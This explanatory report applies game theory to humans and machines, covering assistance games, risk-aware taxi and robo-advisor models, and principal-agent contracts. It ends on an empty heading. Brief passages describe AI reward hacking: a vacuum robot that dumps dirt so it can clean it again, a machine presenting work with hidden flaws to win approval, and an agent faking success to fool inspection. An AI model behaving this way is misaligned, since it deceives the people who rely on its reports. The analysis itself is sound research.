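# Humans and machines with different information as players in a game: when shared and opposed goals lead to different conclusions

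## What turns a human and a machine into players in a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. In his Nobel lecture, *Games with incomplete information*, the economist John Harsanyi describes it as a theory of rational behaviour for people who must choose their moves by guessing at the countermoves. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded it as a systematic theory in 1944. Researchers have since applied it to people and the machines that work for them, such as a passenger and a self-driving taxi, or an investor and the program that manages her portfolio.

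A human and a machine are players in a game because the best choice for each depends on what the other will do, even if the machine's only purpose is to serve the human. They rarely have the same information. The human knows what she wants and how much risk she accepts, while the machine may have data she cannot inspect. What they should do depends largely on how closely their goals agree. If they share one goal, she has a reason to teach the machine and it has a reason to learn from her. As their goals diverge, she gains reasons to doubt its messages and limit what it can do, and in the extreme case to hide her plans from it.

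### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has *players*, a list of *actions* for each of them, and *payoffs*: numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each player. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a textbook, use the case of two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Each must pick a side of the road without knowing the other's choice. Put a human in one car and a driving program in the other, and the payoffs look like this, with the human's first:

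| | Machine keeps left | Machine keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Human keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Human keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *strategy* is a player's plan for choosing. It can be a single action, or it can be *mixed*, meaning that the player picks at random with fixed probabilities. A *best response* is a strategy that earns the player the most against a given strategy of the other player. For example, if the machine keeps left, the human's best response is to keep left. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Here, it is an equilibrium for both players to keep left, and another for both to keep right. In a third equilibrium, each player tosses a coin to choose a side, and they meet head-on half the time.

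So two drivers with exactly the same interests can still crash. Nothing in the table favours left over right, so the best side to drive on depends on what the other driver does. More generally, Shoham and Leyton-Brown argue that the idea of an optimal strategy makes sense for one decision-maker in an uncertain environment, but loses its meaning once the environment contains others who are also choosing. Game theorists look for equilibria instead, but a game can have several, and some may be worse for everyone.

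### Types, a common prior and Bayes' rule

Both drivers can read the whole table, but a human who asks a machine for help can usually read part of the table for their game that the machine cannot. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, argued that theorists had made little progress with such games because of an endless regress. If two players do not know each other's payoffs, the first player's choice depends on what she expects the second player's payoffs to be, on what she thinks he expects hers to be, on what she thinks he thinks she expects his to be, and so on.

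Harsanyi solved this by adding a lottery before play begins. Chance draws a *type* for each player, a label for all the player's private information that affects play. Each player sees only their own type, but both know the odds of the lottery, which later theorists call the *common prior*. This stops the regress, because each player can work out the other's expectations from the common prior. Harsanyi also offered a second picture, in which each player is drawn at random from a population of mixed types. This almost literally describes the situation of a machine sold to thousands of customers. One of his footnotes mentions that others may not know how much risk a player would take for more money. In *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems* (Capponi, Ghanadan and Stern, 2017), the human's type is their tolerance of risk.

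The common prior is a strong assumption, and Harsanyi extended his theory to players whose probabilities could not all come from one prior. With machines the assumption is doubtful in practice, because the starting probabilities may come from the manufacturer and a customer may not know them. The models nevertheless assume that she does, because otherwise she could not work out what the machine will conclude from her behaviour.

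The machine's current probabilities over her types are its *belief*. Bayes' rule says how to revise them: multiply the old probability of each type by the chance that this type would have acted as she did, then rescale so that the results add up to one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, supply a small case to practise on. A human and a machine take turns adding blocks to a structure. She has one of two shapes in mind, and the machine does not know which. At a certain point shape A needs a block at the side, while for shape B a block at the side and a block on top would serve equally well. Suppose that the machine starts with probability 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B. Suppose also that it models her as someone building alone, who tosses a coin when two placements are equally good. She places her block at the side. The new probability of A is

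(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4.

Her move was only weak evidence that she wanted A, since half the people who wanted B would have made the same move, so the machine still guesses that she wants B.

Once there are types, a strategy is a rule for choosing actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) defines these rules for games in which the human and the machine share the human's reward function, but the machine does not know it at the start. The human's strategy assigns an action to every preference she might have, and the machine's strategy assigns an action to every human action it might observe. With two shapes and two placements, the human has four such rules, one of which is "side for A, top for B". An equilibrium is a pair of rules together with beliefs consistent with them. In the calculation above, this means that the 1 and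 the 0.5 must be the frequencies with which each type actually places a block at the side.

### How far the payoffs agree, and who knows what

The rest of this report relies mainly on two properties of a game. The first is how far the players' payoffs agree. In a *common-payoff game*, such as the drivers' game, both players receive the same payoff in every outcome. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example is Matching Pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and the first player takes both coins if they match and the second if they differ. No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other face. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, so neither can exploit the other's habits.

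Every game between these extremes is a *mixed-motive game*. In one of the textbook's examples, two internet users each run software that either slows down when the network is congested or does not. If both slow down, each waits 1 millisecond. If neither does, each waits 3. If only one does, that user waits 4 milliseconds and the other does not wait. Each user does better by not slowing down, whatever the other does, so both wait 3 milliseconds when they could have waited 1. This is an example of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expected much work on humans and machines to concentrate on pure common interest, and asked for more on mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems.

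The other property is the distribution of knowledge. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, describes a game in which one player chooses a number and the other has to guess it, and both get a payoff only if the guess is right. Their interests coincide completely, yet with ten numbers to choose from a blind guess fails nine times in ten. The two properties vary independently, and familiar cases fill every combination:

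| | Both know everything that matters | One knows something the other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Common-payoff** | Two drivers choosing a side of the road | Guessing a partner's number |
| **Mixed-motive** | Two internet users on a congested network | A car owner and a mechanic |
| **Zero-sum** | Chess | Two-player poker |

### The principal and the agent

Economists have worked longest on the mixed-motive case with hidden information, which they call the *principal-agent relation*. A principal delegates a task to an agent, as a car owner does to a mechanic. In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) name two basic ingredients: conflicting objectives and information held by different people. An older theory of teams also assumed that different people hold different information, but it gave all members of a firm the same goal, which puts it in the same cell of the table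 as the number game. Laffont and Martimort argue that if the agent had no private information, a contract could control him perfectly even though his goals conflict with the principal's.

They distinguish three information problems. *Hidden knowledge*, or adverse selection, is something the agent knows about himself or the job that the principal does not. LaCroix's examples include a job applicant, who knows his own skills better than the hiring committee does, and the mechanic, who knows which parts need replacing. *Hidden action*, or moral hazard, is conduct that the principal cannot observe. Laffont and Martimort find an early case in Adam Smith, who reported French landowners' complaints that their sharecroppers used the landowners' cattle to haul goods instead of cultivating the land. The sharecroppers kept all the profit from hauling but had to share the profit from farming.

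In the third problem, *nonverifiability*, both parties know the relevant fact afterwards, but no court can observe it. For example, a client and a translator may both know that a translation is careless but have no way to prove it to a judge. An agreement that depends on such a fact is hard to enforce.

In the first two problems the agent holds the secret, and he usually has the job because of what he knows. Laffont and Martimort quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that a principal selects an agent for his specialised knowledge and so can never hope to check his performance completely. In models of humans and machines, the principal often holds the secret instead, because the secret is her own goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced assistance games, give a reason for the reversal. Human agents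 have their own desires, whereas a machine has the objective its designers put in, so the paper attributes any misalignment entirely to the gap in information. If the designers could write down the right reward function, they could program it into the machine.

That argument holds only if the machine pursues the objective it receives. LaCroix points out that the behaviour that emerges from training may not match even a well-specified objective, a problem AI researchers call inner alignment. The designers then face something much closer to the economists' problem, because there are hidden facts on the agent's side too. The machine may also observe more than the human does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies assistance games in which the human sees only part of the situation. It cites earlier work in which a machine trained on such a human's approval could end up presenting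 work that looked good but had hidden flaws.

### Why the human is more than scenery

When a machine doesn't know a human's goal and has to infer it from her behaviour, her actions may depend on what the machine will do with what it observes. A designer who treats her as part of the environment, to be read like a thermometer, leaves out this dependence. Classic inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, comes close to treating her this way. It assumes that she pursues her task efficiently, without considering who is watching.

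Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a human who makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a machine that watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Only she knows θ, and the machine starts by treating every value as equally likely. If θ is 0.49 and she is working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. A machine that expects this behaviour would infer from two staples that θ is below one half, estimate it at a quarter on average, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the machine's.

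Her behaviour should change where two choices give her the same payoff. If she makes two staples and the machine makes 90 more, her payoff is 92(1 − θ). If both make an even mix, it is 51, and the two payoffs are equal at θ = 41/92. In the equilibrium she makes one of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. A person with no machine watching would do so only at θ = 0.5. Earlier models of assistance had treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard making her a player as crucial, because otherwise the model leaves out her incentive to teach.

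In the block-building example, the mistake can prevent a human who wants shape A from getting it. The machine started with a probability of 0.25 on A. If she places a block at the side, that probability rises only to 0.4, and the machine finishes shape B by adding a block on top. If she places her block on top, she rules A out, and the machine finishes B from the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that she cannot get A whenever the machine starts with a probability of more than two thirds on B. Being more rational would not help her, because the calculation already assumes she is perfectly rational.

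The 0.5 assumes that someone who wants B is indifferent between the two placements, which is false when the machine infers her goal from her actions. A block on top makes it certain that she wants B, while a block at the side leaves some risk of error, so she has reason to prefer the top. A machine that models this reasoning can therefore take a block at the side as a sign that she wants A, and build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this mutual reasoning reaches an optimal pair of strategies, but only in a class of games where the players can match goals to actions without ambiguity.

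Modelling the human as a teacher is also risky, because she may not be teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two ways the machine can misjudge this. It proves that, in any common-payoff game, a human who teaches a machine that takes her actions literally does better than a human who simply does the task with a machine that reads her actions as lessons.

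## How does the basic human-machine model work?

In the paperclip and block-building games, only the human knew what she wanted the machine to make. In Capponi and colleagues' model, the machine knows what the human wants, such as a quick taxi ride or a good return on her savings, but not how much uncertainty she will accept to get it. In *The Robot That Knows You Better Than You Do*, a Columbia Engineering article about the research, Capponi describes the human and machine as sharing one objective. Their interaction is still a game because they have different information and different sensitivities to risk.

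### The parts of the game

The model has these parts, shown here for a passenger in a self-driving taxi:

| Part | Meaning | In the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | The current situation | Where the car is and how heavy the traffic is |
| Machine's actions | What the machine can do | Take one route or another |
| Human's actions | What the human can do | Accept the route or override it |
| Type, θ | The human's aversion to risk, which only she knows | How much she minds an unpredictable journey |
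| Cost vector | A list of costs, one for each type of human | How bad a route is for each type of passenger |
| Prior, p | The starting probabilities of the types | The share of each type among passengers |
| Risk measures, ρH and ρM | Rules that turn an uncertain cost into one number, for the human and for the machine | The scores that each player tries to keep low |

The payoffs here are costs, so lower numbers are better. A common risk measure for the human is the average cost plus θ times the variance, which measures how widely the cost spreads around its average:

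ρH(cost) = mean + θ × variance

A passenger with θ = 0 cares only about the average journey time. The larger θ is, the longer the average journey she will accept in exchange for predictability. This measure penalises a surprisingly short journey as much as a surprisingly long one, which is a known oddity. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on automated investment, lists alternatives that count only the bad surprises.

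### Two kinds of risk

The players face uncertainty from two sources. One, which Capponi and colleagues call context-driven risk, comes from events in the surroundings, such as a traffic jam or a fall in the stock market. The human bears this risk because she is the one who arrives late or loses money. Her θ measures how much it bothers her.

The other is human-driven risk, the risk that the machine serves a different person from the one it expected. Only the machine faces this risk, because the human knows who she is. For each action it could take, the machine has one score for each type of human. Its risk measure, ρM, combines these scores into a single number using the machine's beliefs about the types. The measure may take the average, or it may give extra weight to the types who would be badly served.

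The conflict arises because the machine looks for an action that does well across all the humans it might be serving, while the human in the car cares only about her own score. If she tolerates risk well, she may still get a slow, predictable route because the machine is allowing for the possibility that she is nervous. Capponi and colleagues argue that the game would become cooperative if the machine knew θ.

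### The equilibrium conditions

Write σH for the human's strategy and σM for the machine's. With the notation simplified, the pair is an equilibrium if it satisfies two inequalities. The human's is

ρH(σH, σM; θ) ≤ ρH(σ′H, σM; θ), for every type θ and every other strategy σ′H.

In words, no type of human can lower her own score by acting differently, given what the machine does. This has to hold separately for each type, including types that the machine considers unlikely. The machine's inequality is

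ρM(σH, σM; p) ≤ ρM(σH, σ′M; p), for every other strategy σ′M.

The machine's condition is that it cannot improve its combined score over all the types, given how each type behaves. This condition contains the belief p instead of θ, because the machine doesn't know θ and so cannot adjust its strategy to it.

When the human takes an action a in state s, the machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

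new p(θ) = p(θ) × σH(a | s, θ) / the sum of the same product over all types

Here σH(a | s, θ) is the probability that a human of type θ takes action a in state s. As in the block-building game, the beliefs have to fit the strategies, so an equilibrium must satisfy the inequalities and this update together. If both players have the same payoff, theorists can simplify the search for an equilibrium by imagining a coordinator who gives each player a rule to follow.

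### A taxi with two routes

Suppose that a taxi can take a volatile route, with a mean cost of 30 and a variance of 400, or a steady one, with a mean of 35 and a variance of 100. There are two types of passenger. The relaxed one has θ = 0.01 and the cautious one has θ = 0.05. On the volatile route the relaxed passenger's score is 30 + 0.01 × 400 = 34. The other scores follow in the same way:

| | Volatile route | Steady route |
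|---|---|---|
| **Relaxed passenger (θ = 0.01)** | 34 | 36 |
| **Cautious passenger (θ = 0.05)** | 50 | 40 |

Each passenger has a clear favourite, and a machine that knew θ would simply choose it. Suppose instead that the machine believes with probability p that the passenger is relaxed, that she has no way to intervene, and that the machine minimises the average score. It takes the volatile route if

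34p + 50(1 − p) < 36p + 40(1 − p).

This simplifies to 10(1 − p) < 2p, or p > 5/6. The machine has to be more than 83% sure that the passenger is relaxed to choose the volatile route, because a cautious passenger wrongly given that route loses 10, while a relaxed passenger wrongly given the steady route loses only 2. If 80% of passengers are relaxed, the machine gives everyone the steady route, even though the relaxed passengers would have preferred the volatile one.

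A machine that is averse to human-driven risk must be even more certain that the passenger is relaxed before it takes the volatile route. Suppose it adds 0.05 times the variance of the scores across types to their average. The two scores on the volatile route are 16 apart, so their variance is 256p(1 − p). On the steady route they are 4 apart, so the variance is 16p(1 − p). The machine now takes the volatile route only if 12p² > 10, which means that p must exceed about 0.91. If it considered only the worst case, it would compare 50 with 40 and never take the volatile route while any doubt remained. The passengers' tastes are the same in all these cases, and only the machine's treatment of its uncertainty differs. The more risk-averse machine can therefore put a relaxed passenger on the steady route even though the volatile one would suit that passenger better.

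### The override

Now the passenger can override the machine's choice, but doing so adds 5 to the score for the effort of paying attention and intervening. The machine again minimises the average score.

A cautious passenger on the volatile route will override, because 40 + 5 = 45 is better than 50. A relaxed passenger on the steady route will not, because 34 + 5 = 39 is worse than 36. The volatile route has become less dangerous, since the machine can count on cautious passengers to correct it. It takes that route if

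34p + 45(1 − p) < 36p + 40(1 − p),

which simplifies to 5(1 − p) < 2p, or p > 5/7. The machine now needs to be only 71% sure. With 80% relaxed passengers, it switches to the volatile route.

The machine can now learn from her silence too. If it takes the volatile route and she does nothing, she must be relaxed, because a cautious passenger would have intervened, so the machine's belief that she is relaxed rises from 0.8 to 1. On the steady route neither type intervenes, so the belief stays at 0.8. How much the machine learns from her therefore depends on what it does first.

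These conclusions depend on the cost of overriding. For any cost c between 2 and 10, the threshold is c/(c + 2). If overriding costs more than 10, the cautious passenger puts up with the volatile route, silence is uninformative again, and the threshold returns to 5/6. The machine also needs to be right about how reliably people intervene. If cautious passengers are distracted one time in ten, silence on the volatile route raises the belief from 0.8 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.98. Silence is still strong evidence, but a machine that treats it as proof will keep giving some cautious passengers the wrong route.

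### When the passenger comes back

On a single trip, the machine has no later chance to use what it learns. Capponi and colleagues instead use a dynamic game, in which the machine tries to learn the human's preferences while serving her well, and these aims can conflict.

Suppose the same passenger takes two trips with independent delays, so that the scores add up. If the machine starts with the volatile route, her response reveals her type, and the machine can choose correctly on the second trip. The total is 34 + 34 = 68 for a relaxed passenger and 45 + 40 = 85 for a cautious one, where lower is better. Taking the steady route twice would give totals of 72 and 80. The volatile route is now the better start if p > 5/9. When p is between 5/9 and 5/7, the machine accepts a worse first trip on average in order to learn the passenger's type.

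With three trips, the passenger has a reason to teach the machine her type. If a relaxed passenger gets the steady route first and overrides it, her total is 39 + 34 + 34 = 107, compared with 108 if she stays silent on all three trips. So she overrides, even though this makes the first trip worse for her than silence would. A machine that expects this will take silence on the steady route as a sign that the passenger is cautious. In this equilibrium, a wrong first guess adds 5 to the passenger's total whichever way the machine errs, so the machine starts with the route that suits the more likely type, and the threshold falls to 1/2.

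The threshold fell from 5/6 to 1/2 because the passenger could respond and the machine could remember her response. The payoffs of the two routes stayed the same throughout.

### Measuring the damage with regret

Capponi and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, which is how much worse the human does than she would have done if the machine had known her type. In the taxi, it is possible to work out the regret of three different machines over three trips, when 80% of passengers are relaxed:

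| Machine | Regret of a relaxed passenger | Regret of a cautious passenger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows no overrides | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Allows overrides but does not learn from them | 0 | 15 | 3 |
| Allows overrides and learns from them | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The machine that allows no overrides takes the steady route every time, which lowers a relaxed passenger's payoff by 2 per trip. The machine that doesn't retain corrections takes the volatile route every time, so a cautious passenger has to correct it on every trip, while the machine that learns from corrections needs only one.

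Allowing overrides lowers the average regret, but all the regret that remains falls on the cautious minority instead of the relaxed majority. A designer who worries about the worst-served passenger would prefer the machine that allows no overrides to the forgetful one. The same designer would be nearly indifferent between the machine that allows no overrides, with a worst-case regret of 6, and the learner, with a worst-case regret of 5.

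Capponi and colleagues also ran a small simulation, without human subjects, in which the human has one of three types (θ = 0.01, 0.1 or 0.2), and compared three strategies by their regret. The simulated humans behave as the model assumes, so the results cannot show whether a real passenger would intervene when the model predicts she would, or whether she has a stable θ.

### From taxis to portfolios

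Capponi and several co-authors studied those questions in *robo-advisors*, programs that invest a client's money automatically. Most of these programs estimate the client's attitude to risk with an online questionnaire, but Alsabah and colleagues cite reasons to distrust the answers. People tend to accept more risk in hypothetical situations than in real ones, and in one experiment, the same investors' results on six standard questionnaires correlated only weakly.

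Their own robo-advisor learns from what the investor does. Each month it either chooses a portfolio for her or asks her to choose one herself, which takes her time. Her choice implies a value of θ, because a more risk-averse investor puts less money in stocks. She sometimes acts as though her θ were higher or lower than it is, but she is right on average. The machine asks a fixed number of times in each kind of market, averages the values that her choices imply, and then invests without asking.

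Alsabah and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method comes close to the performance of a machine that knew θ from the start, in all but a limited number of periods. If the investor never made mistakes, one question in each kind of market would be enough. If she does, the number needed grows with the variance of her mistakes and with the precision required. One of their bounds on the number of questions is

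1 + 4σ²/(δξ²),

where σ² is the variance of her mistakes, δ is the acceptable probability of error and ξ is the gap between neighbouring values of θ.

They then chose realistic values for the model, using data on business cycles and market forecasts from the investment company Vanguard. The values of θ run from 2.2 to 8.3 in steps of 0.1, and the investor's mistakes can be as large as 3 in either direction. For an investor in the middle of that range, and a 10% chance of error, the bound is about 12,400 questions in each kind of market. The simulated machine asked five, which would typically leave its estimate of θ off by about 0.8. Within two years, its yearly results were still close to those of the machine that knew θ, so it did not need to know the investor's type exactly to invest well for her.

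The machine also did better than an investor who chose every portfolio herself, even when her time cost nothing, because averaging removed her mistakes. This advantage depends on the assumption that she is right on average. When the machine asks, she picks the portfolio that suits her at that moment, without considering what the machine will conclude from her choice, as the taxi passenger could. She is a source of noisy data, much like the human in inverse reinforcement learning, so the model lacks the strategic part of the 2017 game.

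### A client who changes her mind

Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, dropped the assumptions that θ stays fixed in a given market and that mistakes cancel out. In their model, the client's risk aversion changes with her age, her personal circumstances and the state of the economy. The machine can observe the economy and the passage of time, but it learns of changes in her circumstances only when they communicate. When they do, she reports less risk aversion than she really has if the market has recently done well, and more if it has done badly.

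The machine therefore has to decide how often to ask. Its information goes out of date if it asks rarely, but if it asks often, each report reflects a short stretch of the market, in which random gains and losses have had little time to average out. The paper proves that, when both problems are present, a single interval between conversations minimises an approximation of the machine's error. The formula gives an average error in the client's estimated risk tolerance of about 18% if they communicate every month, 12% every four months, and 18% once a year. These figures assume a fairly strong bias and use the paper's illustrative values for the market and for changes in the client's circumstances. Some companies already discourage frequent changes. Wealthfront, an American robo-advisor, allowed clients to change their risk score only once a month.

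Recessions pose a harder problem because clients tend to become more risk-averse and want to sell stocks when, historically, the expected reward for holding them, relative to the risk, has been higher. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou simulated ten years of investment for a client who keeps 60% of her money in stocks while the economy grows. Her average total return was 74% if she cut this to 42% in recessions, 88% if she kept it at 60%, and 104% if she raised it to 78%, though raising it also made the results more variable. They suggest that the machine should encourage her to hold the proportion steady.

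That advice is in tension with a shared objective. The model treats the client's caution in recessions as part of her actual risk aversion, separate from the bias caused by recent returns. A machine that talks her out of that caution may make her richer, but it no longer minimises her costs as she would score them at the time.

She may even disagree with her later self, because a plan that gives the best balance of mean and variance today may not look best next month, although her risk aversion stays the same. The paper treats the client at each date as a separate player, who chooses only that period's investment and takes the choices of her future selves as given. The solution is an equilibrium found by working backwards from the last period. The game is among the client's successive selves, and the machine computes the equilibrium on their behalf.

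Later researchers have changed how the client communicates. In *Predictable Forward Performance Processes* (2021), she agrees at the start on a schedule of conversations and accepts the machine's assessment of the market. In *PreFER* (2026), Wang and Wong let her score one recommendation at a time, before she knows how the investment turns out. The machine can describe the recommendation in terms of possible gains and losses, so she does not have to state a number for her risk aversion or compare a menu of portfolios. They show that, for one standard family of preferences, the machine can identify her current risk aversion after enough rounds, even if her scores are noisy. Their client does not distort her scores to influence later recommendations.

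A robo-advisor can ask investors before it trades or act on its own. Bianchi (2026) studied real investors whose robo-advisor alerted them when their portfolios drifted too far from target and left the decision to them. After the alerts, investors stayed closer to their targets and earned higher returns. On average, they earned only slightly less by keeping the final say than they would have with automatic rebalancing.

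## If nothing were hidden, would the two sides agree?

In the 2017 model, a machine that knew a client's risk aversion, θ, exactly would not disagree with her. Capponi and colleagues show that the two equilibrium inequalities then become one and the game becomes cooperative. This result follows from how the model defines the machine's payoff, and a different payoff would give a different result, so it does not show that hidden information is the only source of conflict between people and machines.

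### Why the conflict disappears when the machine knows θ

Capponi and colleagues compute the machine's payoff only from the human's scores, which the risk measure ρM combines across the types she might be. If the machine is certain of her type, each action has only one score. Under their rules for risk measures, adding a sure cost to any outcome raises the risk by exactly that cost. So ρM turns a sure score of 34 into 34 plus a constant that is the same for every action, and the machine ranks the actions just as she does.

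In the taxi with two routes, the machines differed in how sure they had to be that the passenger was relaxed before taking the volatile route. If they all know she is relaxed, each compares 34 with 36 and takes the volatile route.

Now suppose that the taxi company adds a cost of its own to the machine's payoff, say 3 for extra fuel on the volatile route. The machine compares 37 with 36 and takes the steady route, although it knows that the passenger prefers the other one. They disagree even though nothing is hidden. Capponi and colleagues do mention one company interest, which is that an investment firm may look bad if its program invests too aggressively for a client it has misjudged. They treat this as part of the risk of mistaking the client's type, so it disappears once the machine knows that type, whereas a commission on certain funds would remain.

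Assistance games build the agreement in more directly, because the machine's payoff is the human's actual reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the machine should always serve the human's reward function, whatever that turns out to be, without copying her desires. A machine that watches her in the morning should learn that she wants coffee, but not come to want coffee itself. Their statement that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the information gap holds for a machine that already has this objective.

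Full information would not make every machine agree with its owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from a standard textbook, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best plan is to clean up some dirt, dump it and clean it up again. Telling this robot everything about its owner's wish for a clean floor would change nothing, because its payoff does not depend on what she wants. Given the same information, a robot with the payoff of an assistance game would stop dumping dirt at once. The designer of the first robot lacked information before it was built, since a designer who had foreseen the dumping would have written a better reward function. But once the robot is at work, information about the owner helps only if the robot's payoff already depends on her goals.

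### How a contract aligns people who disagree

Economists start with an agent whose goals nobody programmed. Laffont and Martimort still hold that a contract could control him perfectly if he had no private information. A small example, using the model in Duke University's lecture slides *Illustration of moral hazard* (2025), shows how this works and what hidden information costs. In the model, the agent chooses between two levels of effort and the project has two possible outcomes.

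A principal hires an agent for a project that is worth 12 to her if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Effort costs the agent 2 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. Both care only about their average gains, and the agent accepts any contract that does not leave him worse off on average.

If she can see his effort, she pays him 2 for making it and nothing otherwise. She nets 0.8 × 12 − 2 = 7.6, compared with 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 if he made no effort and she paid him nothing. He still doesn't care whether the project succeeds, but he does what she wants.

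Suppose instead that she can see only whether the project succeeded, and that she cannot fine him. She pays him w for success and nothing for failure. He makes the effort only if

0.8w − 2 ≥ 0.4w,

so she must pay at least 5. Her average payment is 0.8 × 5 = 4, and she nets 9.6 − 4 = 5.6. The project succeeds as often as before, but 2 of the gain has moved from her to him.

This result depends on the ban on fines. If she pays him 3 for success and he pays her 2 for failure, his pay still differs by 5 between the two outcomes, so he still makes the effort. His average pay falls to 2, and she nets 7.6 again. Lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management state the general result: hidden effort costs the principal nothing if the agent is *risk-neutral*, meaning he cares only about averages. Slides from Columbia University describe the simplest way to achieve this, which is to sell the firm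 to the agent. Here he would pay 7.6 for the project in advance and keep the 12 if it succeeded.

| | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Principal's average gain | Agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible effort** | 2 | 2 | 7.6 | 0 |
| **Hidden effort, no fines** | 5 | 0 | 5.6 | 2 |
| **Hidden effort, fines allowed** | 3 | −2 | 7.6 | 0 |
| **No effort** | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |

Hidden effort can also prevent work that is worth doing. Suppose success is worth only 8. Effort still adds more (0.4 × 8 = 3.2) than it costs (2), and if the principal could see it, she would net 6.4 − 2 = 4.4. If effort is hidden and she cannot fine him, she nets 6.4 − 4 = 2.4 by paying for it. She nets 3.2 by paying nothing, even with the lower chance of success, so she pays nothing and he makes no effort.

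Observing the agent's effort is not enough for the principal to control the agent. Laffont and Martimort also assume that the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a court will enforce the contract. And she needs to have something the agent wants.

### What could play the part of the wage?

The wage motivates the agent because he wants money, whatever he thinks of the project. The nearest counterpart for a machine is the reward in training, a number that a developer attaches to good results to make the behaviour that produced them more common. Like the payment for success, the reward can depend only on what the developer observes. But it costs her nothing, however large it is, and she can make it negative, so training has no counterpart to the expense of the wage or the ban on fines.

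The problem of observation remains. Suppose that the agent can also fake success, which costs him 1 and fools the principal nine times in ten. If she pays w for apparent success, he earns 0.9w − 1 on average by faking and 0.8w − 2 by making the effort. Faking is better for him at every w, so a larger reward does not help. A fine for apparent failure doesn't help either, because he would incur it less often by faking. A better inspection would help. If it caught half of his fakes, a payment of 5 would be enough again, since he would earn 1.5 by faking and 2 by making the effort. A developer who raises the reward without improving her inspection has the same problem.

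Training also differs from a wage because a trained machine keeps behaving as it learned to after training stops, while an employee whose pay stops will usually leave. In this respect, training is more like choosing an agent's goals than paying the agent. With a commercial machine, the real wage goes to the company that runs it. A passenger can pay a taxi company for a punctual ride, and a court can fine the company, so the economists' contract applies to the company much as it would to any other agent.

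### Are differing goals necessary or sufficient?

In 2022 LaCroix argued that differing goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. When nothing is hidden, a contract can control an agent whose goals differ from the principal's. Two players with the same goal can still fail if they have no way to share what they know, as in the game of guessing a partner's number. LaCroix concluded that these problems are fundamentally about information, although differing goals may make them worse.

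The argument against sufficiency requires more than openness between the two parties. LaCroix counts nonverifiability as an information problem, so a contract can fail even when neither party hides anything from the other. LaCroix also accepts in a footnote that the claim is a theorem about an idealised model and may not describe real dealings.

The term has a broader meaning in the argument against necessity than in economics. Laffont and Martimort treat conflicting goals as a basic ingredient of the problem. The distinction matters because problems with and without conflicting goals have different remedies. The number game is solved as soon as the partner can say her number, since she has no reason to lie. Talking doesn't solve the car owner's problem, because a dishonest mechanic will tell her that more parts need replacing than actually do.

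LaCroix's test also counts against the conclusion that information is fundamental. When the principal sells the project to the agent, the principal loses nothing, although their goals differ and the agent's effort is hidden. So hidden information is not enough to cause a loss either, even when goals differ.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) keeps the argument for economics but attributes the problems there to the interplay of incentives and information. For AI, the paper drops half of the argument. Designers have to write down a machine's goals, which LaCroix considers impossible to do completely and correctly, and a badly specified objective can cause misalignment by itself. This improves on the earlier position because it covers the vacuum-cleaning robot that keeps dumping dirt no matter how much anyone tells it.

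LaCroix also asks whose goals count, since developers, companies, users and other people affected by a machine may want different things. If a taxi company writes down its own goals perfectly and the machine pursues them, the two agree completely. But a relaxed passenger may get the steady route because it saves the company fuel.

### One goal, no secrets and two good plans

Players who share a goal and have no secrets can still fail to coordinate, like the two drivers in a country without traffic rules. A passenger and her taxi driver can miss each other if a station has two equally good exits and each picks one without seeing the other's choice.

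Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The best pair of strategies in an assistance game is the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her θ. A real machine also has to allow for a partner who follows a different plan. They leave the case of several equally good plans to future work.

In practice the problem is often easy to fix. The taxi can use the north exit every time, wait until it sees where the passenger is standing, or send her a message. But if messages sometimes get lost, even a long exchange may not be enough.

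### The electronic mail game

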